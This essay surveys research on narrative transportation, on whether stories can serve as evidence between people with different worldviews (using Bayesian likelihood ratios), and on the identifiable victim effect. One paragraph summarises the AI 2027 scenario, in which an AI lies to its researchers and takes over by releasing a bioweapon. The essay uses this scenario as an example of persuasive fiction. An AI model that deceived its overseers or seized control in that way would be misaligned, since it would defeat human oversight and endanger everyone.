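# Narrative Transportation and Whether Stories Can Be Evidence Across Worldviews

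## Stories, evidence and disagreement between worldviews

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story through attention, mental imagery and feeling. Psychologists study it because absorbed readers tend to come away believing more of what the story implies, whether it was labeled fact or fiction. Experiments alone cannot settle when a story gives someone a reason to believe something and when it only leaves an impression. The question is hardest when writer and reader have different worldviews. Someone who thinks drug companies are corrupt and someone who thinks they are mostly careful can read the same novel about a suppressed drug trial, and it is not obvious that the novel gives either of them a reason to think differently.

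### Narrative and fiction

A narrative, or story, is an account of particular events, connected in time and by cause, usually with characters who act and are affected. The causal connection separates a story from a list. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, discusses the standard example, from the novelist E. M. Forster, in which a king dies and then a queen dies. Adding that she died of grief gives her death a cause. The philosopher Noël Carroll requires such a link, so for him "I woke up; later I dressed" is not a narrative. Velleman doubts that causation is the main thing that makes an account a story. His counterexample is Aristotle's tale of a man who murdered Mitys and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. Only chance connects the two deaths, yet people hear a story, which Velleman explains by saying that the ending resolves a feeling the beginning aroused. Both the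 causal link and the emotional resolution matter to whether stories can be evidence, because only the causal link is a claim that can be true or false.

A work of fiction invites its audience to imagine its content, but does not necessarily ask them to believe it. Fiction is different from falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), a physics textbook with mistakes is not fiction, and a historical novel whose invented scenes happened to match real events still would be. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. Kendall Walton argues that the invitation to imagine comes from the text's function, and Gregory Currie that it comes from the author's intention, while Stacie Friend rejects strict conditions and treats fiction and non-fiction as two broad genres. Novels also contain assertions. Harriet Beecher Stowe meant readers of *Uncle Tom's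 Cabin* to believe her comments on slavery and Christianity, so calling a work a novel does not settle which sentences readers are only meant to imagine.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. The story describes, date by date, how AI systems might overtake human beings, and they presented it as their "best guess" about the future. In the darker of its two endings, an invented American company called OpenBrain keeps racing China despite signs that its AI has been lying to its researchers. The US government spreads the system through its military, and once the AI has enough robots, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

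### Causing a belief and supporting it

Suppose a reader finishes that ending and thinks an AI takeover is more likely than she did that morning. The story may have caused this change without supporting it, that is, without making the new belief more reasonable than the old one. A psychologist can test whether the story caused the change by randomly assigning people to read it or something else and comparing what the two groups believe afterwards. This experiment can't show whether the story supported the change, because the groups would differ in the same way whether the readers had learned something or been misled.

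Evidence, in the sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), is the kind of thing that can make a difference to what a person is justified in believing. A story can persuade a reader without giving her evidence in this sense. A thriller about a plane crash may leave her afraid of flying, although the plane crashed only because the writer needed a crash for the plot. Evidence can also fail to persuade. A dull case report about a drug's side effect may leave a doctor unmoved, although it ought to worry her.

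Velleman gives a reason to expect that stories will often persuade people of claims they do not support. When people have two incompatible accounts of an event, they tend to believe the one that better explains how it came about, which is sensible if the explanation is real. But a story's emotional resolution feels much like an explanation, and an audience can mistake it for one. The death of Mitys's murderer is a wild coincidence, and anyone who does not believe in avenging spirits ought to doubt that it happened. Velleman suspects that most people believe it more than they should because it feels fitting, and he warns that storytelling in a courtroom is often "a means to being believed for no good reason".

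Velleman bases this diagnosis on reflection and does not measure how much extra credence people give a story. The diagnosis also covers only the effects a story has through feeling. A story can also contain true causal information, which a reader can learn from whatever she feels while reading. And a belief may be true even if its cause is suspect. A reader shaken by *AI 2027* may be right about AI, and may have good grounds for her view, but being shaken is not one of those grounds.

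### Worldviews and deep disagreement

What a piece of evidence supports depends on what a person already believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Koplik spots, a reliable sign of measles. A doctor who knows this and sees the spots has a reason to think the patient has measles, but someone who doesn't know it has no such reason and would be unreasonable to conclude it. That difference is easy to resolve by telling him about the connection. It is harder to resolve a difference between two people who have the same information but started with different views of what was probable, or who accept different tests. Thomas Kuhn and Rudolf Carnap, for different reasons, both allowed that two fully informed scientists could hold incompatible theories on the same data without either being irrational.

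A worldview, or framework, is the full set of background beliefs, starting probabilities and standards for what counts as evidence that a person brings to a subject. A deep disagreement is a dispute in which the parties share too few of these for ordinary argument to settle it.

The term "deep disagreement" comes from Fogelin (2005), *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, a paper first published in 1985. In a normal argument, as Robert Fogelin calls it, people share many unstated beliefs. Two people arguing over whether to pick up the fish or the ice cream last both know that ice cream melts, and two baseball fans who disagree about a player's triples agree that the record book decides the matter. Fogelin holds that the whole language of argument, including the charge that someone is biased, depends on this common ground for its force. A deep disagreement arises when people's framework propositions,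 the commitments they usually argue from, clash. It persists after each side has answered every ordinary criticism, and agreement on the facts does not end it. Opponents over abortion can agree on when the heartbeat begins and when the fetus becomes viable, and still disagree about its moral status. Each position rests on a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs, models and ways of living, so exposing a single hidden premise does not help much. Quoting Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion," Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve such disputes.

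If that is right, a story that changed someone's mind in a deep disagreement would persuade her without giving her a reason to change it. But Fogelin's conclusion is open to dispute. Larry Wright separates a modest claim in the paper, that argument cannot settle some disagreements, from the radical claim that nothing rational can. The modest claim leaves room for stories, since a story might show a reader something that gives her grounds to change her mind without arguing from shared premises. Feldman (2005) rejects the radical claim because two people who cannot convince each other may still end the dispute rationally if both suspend judgment, though that may not be much of a resolution. Henderson (2020) points to another reading of Fogelin, on which his central concern is the role of common ground in argument. On that reading, the question is how much common ground a given piece of evidence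 needs.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory can make this precise. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives, tells a person who learns of the observation to multiply the two:

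new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the observation:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged, so the observation is not evidence either way.

When the evidence is a story, E is the fact that particular people, with particular knowledge and motives, tried to write such a story and produced this one. A reader of *AI 2027* has observed an attempt to write out a path to an AI takeover, with a certain amount of detail and certain gaps, but has not observed the bioweapon it describes. The likelihood ratio is therefore the probability that such a story would come out this well if a takeover is coming, divided by the probability that it would if no takeover is coming.

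Two hypothetical readers, Ruth and Karl, disagree about the hypothesis that AI systems will take control from human beings this century. Ruth gives it a probability of 30% and Karl gives it 1%. Both think a team of this kind would produce a story this coherent 60% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 50% of the time if it is false. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 60/50, or 1.2. Ruth multiplies her odds of 0.429 by 1.2 and gets 0.514, a probability of about 34%. The same calculation raises Karl's probability from 1% to 1.2%.

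Now suppose that Karl's worldview includes a distrust of scenarios. He thinks that clever writers can make any catastrophe seem plausible, and that this team would have produced an equally coherent story 90% of the time whether or not a takeover is coming. His likelihood ratio is 90/90, or 1, so the story doesn't change his estimate of the chance of a takeover.

| Reader | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
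|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 1.2 | 0.429 | 0.514 | 34% |
| Karl, using Ruth's ratio | 1% | 1.2 | 0.0101 | 0.0121 | 1.2% |
| Karl, using his own ratio | 1% | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1% |

No number of stories will move Karl from 1% if the ratio is 1, though to an onlooker he looks just as stubborn at 1.2%. With a ratio of 1.2, five independent stories of the same strength would take Ruth past even odds, and twenty-six would take Karl there. Real scenarios borrow from one another, so their ratios do not simply multiply in this way.

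Ruth could show Karl that his ratio was wrong if they were arguing about a medical test. Somebody has counted how often the test comes back positive in sick and in healthy people, so people who disagree about whether a patient is ill can still agree on those rates and differ only on how likely the illness was before the test. Nobody has such counts for stories of AI takeover. Each reader has to estimate how easily people who are wrong can come up with a good story, and that estimate comes largely from the worldview in dispute.

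A ratio slightly above 1 is a low bar for evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein points out that learning that Mark Spitz, the Olympic swimming champion, has gone swimming raises the probability that he has just drowned, but is hardly evidence that he has. Anyone who shares that intuition will require a ratio higher than 1.2 before counting a story as evidence.

### When the ratios fall on opposite sides of 1

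A difference in worldview can also reverse which way evidence points. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) imagine two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is ahead. One believes that Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes that Smith is playing Black and concludes the opposite, though neither has reasoned badly. Jern and colleagues proved that, in simple cases with a hypothesis, an observation and one further factor, two people who agree on how probable the observation is under each hypothesis cannot move in opposite directions, whatever their starting probabilities. To do so, they must disagree about a further factor that affects the observation other than through the hypothesis, such as the colour of Smith's pieces.

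In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson had people read a story about church leaders who conspired to hide new evidence against the belief that Jesus was the son of God. Less religious participants became less sure of their religious beliefs, while strongly religious participants became more sure. Batson suspected that believers had overcompensated in response to a threat. Jern and colleagues offer another explanation, based on worldview. Under the Christian worldview in their model, followers of the true son of God should expect attacks on their faith, so the probability of such a challenge is 60% if Jesus was the son of God and 40% if he was not. Under the secular worldview, the probability is 1% if he was and 40% if he was not. By Bayes' rule, a reader who is 90% confident in the Christian worldview goes from 82% to 87% confident that Jesus was the son of God, while a reader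 who is 10% confident in that worldview goes from 18% to 14%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 for the first reader and 0.76 for the second.

Jern and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the point and do not claim that Batson's participants reasoned this way. Defensiveness may well explain the result. But their model shows that we can't conclude that one group must have been irrational just because the two moved apart. When they drew the probabilities at random, between 5% and 12% of their simulated pairs moved apart in this way, so the outcome is uncommon but not extremely rare.

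A story can be evidence across two worldviews only if both sides put its likelihood ratio on the same side of 1, though they need not agree on the figure. If Ruth says 1.2 and Karl says 1.05, the story gives both of them some reason to raise their estimates, and they can argue about how much. If Karl says 1, or says 0.9 because he takes the use of a story as a sign that better evidence was lacking, the story is evidence for a takeover only on Ruth's estimate. Telling Karl how many other readers it has moved would not change that, unless he already had some reason to think such readers are moved more often by what is true.

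## Narrative transportation and its effect on belief

Whether stories lead readers toward the truth more often than away from it depends on how stories change readers' beliefs. Much of the research on this starts from a metaphor in *Experiencing Narrative Worlds*, a 1993 book by the psychologist Richard Gerrig. He compared a reader to a traveler who goes some distance from her own world, loses access to parts of it while she is away, and returns somewhat changed by the journey.

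Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned the metaphor of transportation into a testable theory. In their account, a reader whose attention, imagery and feelings all converge on a story loses touch with parts of the real world. She may not notice someone entering the room and, more importantly, may not recall facts that contradict the story. She can feel strongly about events she knows never happened, and after an unhappy ending she may keep imagining how it could have gone differently.

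Psychologists have since softened the claim about lost facts. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, say that absorption rises and falls during a story and that attention is most focused at suspenseful moments. They cite measurements by Tchernev and colleagues in which more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. A novel about a dying father will remind some readers of their own fathers. Such memories reinforce the story's message if they fit it, but a reader whose experience contradicts the story may become critical and stop being absorbed. So even a deeply absorbed reader can probably check the story against some of her own knowledge.

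### Absorption and the weighing of arguments

When Green and Brock wrote, the leading theories of persuasion were about arguments. According to one of them, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are willing and able to think about a message examine its arguments, while everyone else relies on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Green and Brock call this careful thinking divergent because the person relates the message to her own opinions, memories and knowledge, whereas in transportation all her thoughts are focused on the story. A student who reads an essay in favor of compulsory final exams might write that such exams are a bad idea. After a story about the murder of a child, Green and Brock's participants wrote things like "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life". The researchers could not classify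 these thoughts as for or against the beliefs they were studying.

Green and Brock suggest three ways absorption in a story could change a reader's beliefs without her weighing arguments. She may raise fewer objections to what the story implies. The story may feel like something she has lived through, and direct experience is a powerful source of attitudes. She may also grow fond of the characters and give more weight to what they think. To explain the first, Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe whatever they read or hear by default and that disbelieving it takes further effort. An absorbed reader is reluctant to stop and make that effort, and she has few occasions to, because stories usually imply their claims without stating them. If Gilbert is right, labeling a story as fiction would not protect a reader much, since she would still have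 to reject its implied claims one at a time.

### The transportation scale

Green and Brock measured absorption with a 15-item questionnaire that people filled in after reading. Eleven items are general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "The narrative affected me emotionally". Some of these are scored in reverse, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative". The other four ask whether the reader had a vivid image of particular characters or things in the story. Each item is rated from 1 to 7, so totals range from 15 to 105.

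As a check, Green and Brock rewrote their murder story so that the little girl just giggles at a clown blowing bubbles. Among 38 students, the average score was 74 for the original story and 62 for the rewritten one. Scores had almost no relation to how much people enjoy thinking in general, which fits the view that absorption is different from careful thought.

### Four experiments

The murder story was "Murder at the Mall", a true account that Green and Brock adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. A psychiatric patient stabs a small girl to death while she is shopping with her college-age sister. Some copies had a bold notice that the events had been reported in an Ohio newspaper, and others had a notice that the text came from a fiction magazine.

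Afterwards, participants estimated how often stabbings happen and said how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, whether the world is just, and whether crime pays. The story suggests through its events, but never states, that stabbings are common, that patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. It also suggests that crime doesn't pay, since the killer gains nothing.

Green and Brock ran three experiments with this story, on 97, 69 and 274 students, and split each group at its median transportation score. Each cell in the table shows the average for the more absorbed half, then the average for the less absorbed half. Higher numbers mean closer agreement with what the story implies.

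| Belief | 97 students | 69 students | 274 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbings are common | 11.4 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 10.2 | 11.6 / 10.8 |
| Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 95.9 / 87.5 | 88.7 / 85.9 | 97.5 / 94.3 |
| The world is unjust | 55.9 / 50.7 | 70.7 / 65.7 | 66.3 / 59.6 |
| Crime doesn't pay | 47.7 / 46.2 | 50.8 / 40.0 | 44.0 / 38.4 |

The more absorbed half of readers held beliefs closer to the story's in all twelve comparisons. Only five of the differences were statistically significant on their own, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. When Green and Brock combined the experiments, the differences were significant for all four beliefs, but they were modest. In the largest experiment, the two halves' beliefs about violence differed by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

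The 69 students also went back through the text and circled "false notes", passages that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The less absorbed readers circled 10.5 on average and the more absorbed readers 4.1. Green and Brock take this as a sign that absorption makes people less critical. Noticing more false notes may instead have made it harder for readers to become absorbed.

To test whether absorption caused the change in belief, Green and Brock had to vary it themselves. They asked some of the 69 students to imagine themselves as the sister, as an actor would, and others simply to pay attention. A third group had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. The average absorption scores were 74, 71 and 65, but the differences were not reliable, and several students in the third group said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten their task. In the experiment with 274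 students, the acting instructions again had no effect.

The last experiment, with 258 participants, used a less gripping story. In "Two Were Left", a boy and his dog are starving on an iceberg. Neither can bring himself to kill the other, and a pilot rescues them after seeing the sun glint on the knife that the boy has thrown away. This time, looking for hard words lowered absorption, from an average of 64 to 59. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the story's values of loyalty and friendship averaged 4.86 among ordinary readers, 4.65 among those looking for hard words, and 4.50 among people who had read an unrelated story or none at all.

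Because Green and Brock assigned the instructions at random, this experiment is their best evidence that absorption changes beliefs. However, the readers told to look for words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant, though it remained significant when they adjusted for another measure of comprehension.

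The labels did not change how absorbed readers were in any of the four experiments, and they had no significant effect on beliefs across all the participants. The result was the same for a set of students who read that the murder was a doctor's dream. About a third of the people who read the murder story could not correctly say afterwards whether it was supposed to be true, so perhaps they had ignored the label. But readers of "Two Were Left" had to confirm the label before they began, nearly all of them remembered it, and it still made no difference.

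Among readers who remembered the label correctly, beliefs differed by label in a few cases. In the group of 69, those who thought the murder was news agreed more with the story on psychiatric patients and crime. In the group of 97, those who thought it was fiction gave higher estimates of violence. Samples this small could easily miss a small effect of labeling, so the results do not show that people treat fact and fiction identically.

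### Learning false facts from fiction

In other experiments, characters say false things outright. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, used a story called "The Kidnapping", about a student whose abduction turns out to be a prank. The characters make claims about the world, half of them true and half false. In one version of a conversation, a character might claim that most forms of mental illness are contagious, and in another version that they are not. These claims affected what readers later judged to be true in the real world. From a second experiment, Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers partly merge fictional information with their real-world knowledge and partly keep it separate in memory.

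Familiarity with a story's setting may offer some protection against its weak claims. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis found in 1997 that students accepted weak claims from a story set at another university but not from one set at their own. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, repeated these experiments three times, questioned whether the effect was limited to unfamiliar settings, and reported only "mixed corroboration" of the original results.

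Readers seem to pick up errors from fiction even when they already know the right answer. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) found that people who read short stories used them to answer questions on a later general knowledge test. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), neither warning students that fiction contains errors nor making the stories easier to read, to free up their attention, reduced their reliance on the stories. In a third experiment, the effect was reduced but not eliminated. Participants in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) had answered some of the same questions correctly before reading the stories, sometimes with the highest possible confidence. They still repeated the stories' errors later, as often for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

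Absorbed readers may still have access to what they know, as Green and Appel say, but they often fail to use it. However, a wrong answer on a quiz doesn't always reflect a false belief. Someone who has just read that the capital of Russia is St. Petersburg may write it down because it is the first city that comes to mind, then correct herself if a friend looks surprised.

### Whether the effect grows with time

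Appel and Richter (2007) predicted that these errors would grow stronger over time, on the theory that people gradually integrate what they have read into the rest of their knowledge. Their 81 participants read either a story containing true and false assertions or a control story. The false assertions had a large effect immediately and a still larger one on people tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs than usual just after the story, but after two weeks their certainty had returned to normal. If that is right, readers cannot rely on a feeling of doubt to identify which beliefs they got from a novel.

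The increase might be due to chance, since the experiment was small and the people tested after two weeks were a separate group. Appel and Mara (2013) cite further studies in which the effects of fiction lasted, but an effect can last without growing. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of experiments with films, television and radio, found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations immediately and 0.20 after a delay, which was not a significant difference. But the two figures come mostly from different studies. Researchers who measured both short-term and long-term effects in the same study almost always found a decline. Growth over time therefore looks like the exception, though some effects were still detectable after more than a year.

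### The size of the effect

Rahmani and colleagues combined 77 experiments with 24,380 participants in a meta-analysis. In 63 of the experiments, researchers compared people who had seen or heard a story with people who had received no message or an unrelated one. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations in the direction of the story's message. It was 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behavior. An effect of 0.24 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 59% of it.

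The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people encounter the story under more ordinary conditions. The margin of error for the field average includes zero. Reading a novel at home is more like the field experiments, so the overall average may exaggerate the effect stories usually have.

These figures do not show that stories persuade better than other messages do. Only 14 of the experiments compared a story with a non-narrative message of equivalent content. Stories had an average advantage of 0.23, but this was not significant, with plausible values from −0.13 to 0.60. For beliefs, the estimated advantage was 0.01. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people are willing to sit through them. That may well be true, but none of the experiments tested it by letting people choose between a story and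 a lecture.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, made the same comparison in another set of 14 studies, nearly all on health, which included written stories as well as recordings. They did find a significant advantage for stories, of 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at a later test, an average of two months afterwards. The advantage appeared in attitudes and intentions and, at the later test, in behavior. They too found no significant difference in beliefs. Stories may be somewhat better than arguments at making people favor getting a cancer test, for example, but there is little sign that they are better at convincing people of facts about cancer.

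### Why a correlation does not show that absorption changes beliefs

Most research on transportation measures how absorbed people were in a story and checks whether the more absorbed ones agree with it more. In *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) combined 132 results of this general kind from 76 articles. Absorption had a correlation of 0.26 with story-consistent beliefs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and 0.44 with attitudes. The correlation with critical thoughts was −0.20, so more absorbed people tended to have fewer critical thoughts.

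Such a correlation can appear even if the story has no effect. Suppose 100 people read "Murder at the Mall" and none of them change their minds. Fifty already thought malls were dangerous, and because the subject worries them, 35 of them get absorbed. Only 15 of the other fifty do. Then 70% of the absorbed readers think malls are dangerous, compared with 30% of the rest. A researcher who saw only the answers given after the story might conclude that absorption had persuaded people. One item on Green and Brock's scale makes this more likely. Readers rate whether the events are "relevant to my everyday life", and people who are already afraid of malls have more reason to agree.

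Green and Brock addressed this problem in a smaller study, in which 50 students reported their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, but absorption did predict how much they changed their views about psychiatric patients and about justice in the world. This counts against the idea that agreement causes absorption. But impressionable people may both become absorbed in stories and change their minds easily, without the absorption causing the change.

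How researchers ask their questions can also inflate the correlation. In van Laer and colleagues' data, the average correlation between absorption and its supposed effects was 0.34 in studies that used Green and Brock's scale and 0.56 in studies that used other scales. Van Laer and colleagues suspect that many of the other scales put people in a good mood by starting with positively worded questions, and that the mood affected the rest of their answers.

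Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, show that absorption in a text can correlate with agreement without explaining why a story persuades. They wrote a story about Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare, and a non-narrative argument for the same policies. Then they assigned these texts at random in three samples. Compared with the argument, the story produced less absorption in a national sample of 1,747 adults, about the same among 297 state legislators, and more among 500 people on a website that recruits volunteers for research. Yet in all three samples, people who were more absorbed supported the policies more, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. In the national sample, the story still won over more of the people who had opposed the policies than the argument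 did, so something other than greater absorption must have persuaded them.

Oschatz and Marker tried to estimate how much of the advantage of stories is due to absorption. In the seven studies that allowed the calculation, absorption accounted for about 0.01 standard deviations of the advantage immediately and no detectable amount at the later test. Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, and the estimate depends partly on correlations because absorption can't be assigned at random. The experiments with control groups leave little doubt that stories change beliefs, but how much of the change is due to absorption is far less certain.

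### Whether beliefs from stories are unjustified

This research suggests an argument against trusting what people pick up from stories. A story changes beliefs in much the same way whether it is true or false, and a process that works the same way regardless of truth cannot justify a belief. Therefore, the beliefs that stories produce are unjustified.

The labeling experiments support this argument less than they seem to. "Murder at the Mall" was a true story under every label, so the experiments show that readers ignored the label, not that they would ignore whether a story was true. Readers also respond to how lifelike a story is, and van Laer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between lifelikeness and absorption. Lifelikeness is some guide to truth, though a poor one, since a good writer can make almost anything lifelike. The experiments on false facts are more worrying, because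 participants repeated errors they had earlier known were wrong.

Even if readers accept whatever the characters say, their beliefs may still have support, depending on who writes the stories. In "The Kidnapping", the experimenters decided which claims would be true, and a reader was as likely to meet the false version of a claim as the true one. The likelihood ratio of each claim was therefore 1, and a reader who knew about the design would have had no reason to believe any of them. If a historical novelist gets such details right 95% of the time, the ratio for a detail in her book is 95/5, or 19, which is strong evidence. Readers may think in exactly the same way in both cases. But they need some reason to believe that this novelist checks her facts, because if they would have trusted a careless one just as readily, they were merely lucky.

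A plot, however, gives readers no good reason to think that events like those it depicts are common, as with the thriller about a plane crash. Writers would choose murders whether stabbings were common or rare, so readers of "Murder at the Mall" had no good reason to raise their estimates. This includes readers who correctly believed that the murder had happened, since one more case barely changes the frequency in a country the size of the United States. The argument's conclusion is right here, but the reason is how writers select their plots.

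The argument also discredits too much of the belief. In the experiment with the boy and his dog, reading the story raised average agreement from 4.50 to about 4.75. Readers already held most of their belief about loyalty before they read the story, and its flaws cannot undermine the grounds they already had. Suppose Ruth finishes *AI 2027* giving a takeover 40%, although by her own likelihood ratio the story supports a rise only from 30% to 34%. She should give up the last six points, which may come from the mood of the ending or simply from having pictured it, but she has no reason to give up the other 34. However, she can't feel where the supported part ends. It would help to ask which parts of the story would still have changed her mind in a dull summary.

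## The identifiable victim effect

A charity raising money for famine relief will often tell the story of one hungry child. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more help to one specified person than to unspecified or statistical victims. Several large experiments have failed to find the effect, which psychologists had for years treated as a classic case of emotion outweighing statistics. The effect concerns what people give, and someone can give more to one child without believing anything false about famine, so whether one victim's story gives a reader a reason to believe something is a separate question.

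The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He thought strangers would send coins to save her, but few would care about a report that without a new tax, hospitals would decline and slightly more people would die. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, quote his remark that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Their own example is Jessica McClure, a child trapped in a Texas well, whose family received over $700,000 from the public. They estimate that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care.

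### A victim chosen but not described

Jessica differed from a statistical victim in four ways. People saw pictures of her, she was certain to suffer without help, the accident had already happened, and she was the only person in the well, so saving her meant saving everyone in danger. In 1997, Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested whether each difference explained the effect and found strong support only for the last. People care more about a disease that kills 100 people out of 100 than about one that kills 100 people across a whole country.

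Small and Loewenstein tested whether it matters that the victim is a particular person, even if donors know nothing about her. In an experiment with 76 students, everyone started with $10 and half lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could give some of it to someone who had lost theirs, identified only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The average gift was $3.42 from those who drew the number before deciding and $2.12 from those who drew it afterwards.

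Small and Loewenstein found a smaller difference with a real charity. They paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families. Each letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one later. No letter identified the chosen family. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen and $2.33 if it had not, a difference that was only just significant. When Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to a separate group of 42 students, both versions produced about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility, so they could not say why the choice mattered.

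These experiments isolate identifiability, which is whether the victim is already a particular person or family. Identifiability does not require a single victim, since eight named children are identifiable too. Vividness is how easily a reader can picture the harm, and a description of an anonymous crowd can be vivid. Transportation, which Green and Brock measured with their questionnaire, is absorption in a story. A number on a slip of paper identifies a victim without a picture or a story.

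### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments on the effect changed several of these things at once. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a university campus $5 and gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that any money they donated would go to her. Others read statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children.

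In an experiment with 121 people, half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In another, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". The table shows average gifts out of $5 in these two experiments and in a third, where 159 people read the letter without a lesson or questions beforehand.

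| Experiment | Before the letter | Gift after reading about Rokia | Gift after reading statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 people | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 121 people | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 159 people | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 165 people | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 165 people | Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

A third group in the experiment with 159 people read about Rokia and the statistics together, and gave only $1.43. Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought weakens sympathy for one victim without creating any for large numbers of victims. They see the bias as valuing lives inconsistently. They do not claim that people gave Rokia too much or the others too little, because there is no correct amount to give.

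The evidence that sympathy caused the larger gifts is indirect. In the experiment with 121 people, those who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. But among people who read about her without the lesson, feelings and gifts were more closely related than in the other groups. Apart from any effect on sympathy, the statistics may have lowered gifts to Rokia by making readers think that $5 would make little difference when millions are hungry.

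### Attempts to repeat the findings

In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. That is about 0.1 standard deviations, less than half the average effect of stories in Rahmani and colleagues' review. The three largest studies found almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.004 in one study of 12,802 people. Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly in narrow circumstances, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of one poor child, much like the letter about Rokia.

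Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with a method meant to correct for this and got an estimate of 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. However, according to *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, the method can pull an estimate toward zero twice, once by assuming in advance that small effects are more likely and again by averaging in models where the effect is exactly zero. A true effect of 0.20 standard deviations could come out as 0.05. Real effects in opposite directions can also average to zero.

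Other evidence against the effect does not depend on that method. Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia experiments, using hypothetical donations, and found no effect. They estimated that identifying the victim accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation in donations, compared with 6% in the original experiment with 121 people. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and records it as a failure.

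Majumder and colleagues repeated a different experiment, in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had found in 2005 that Israeli students would contribute most to a single, identified sick child. In the new version, 2,003 Americans read about one child or eight children who needed a $500,000 drug, with or without names, ages and pictures, and said how much of an imagined $5 they would donate. Among the 1,835 people kept for the analysis, donations did not differ significantly with the number of children, whether they were identified, or the combination of the two. People did offer less to identified children described as Russian than to those described as American.

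Imagined money is a weak test of generosity because people probably overstate their altruism when a choice costs them nothing, as Bekkers (2026) argues in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*. Overstating it equally for every victim would not by itself hide the effect. The $5 limit is a more serious problem because about 36% of participants in one of Majumder and colleagues' groups chose the maximum and could not show a stronger wish to help.

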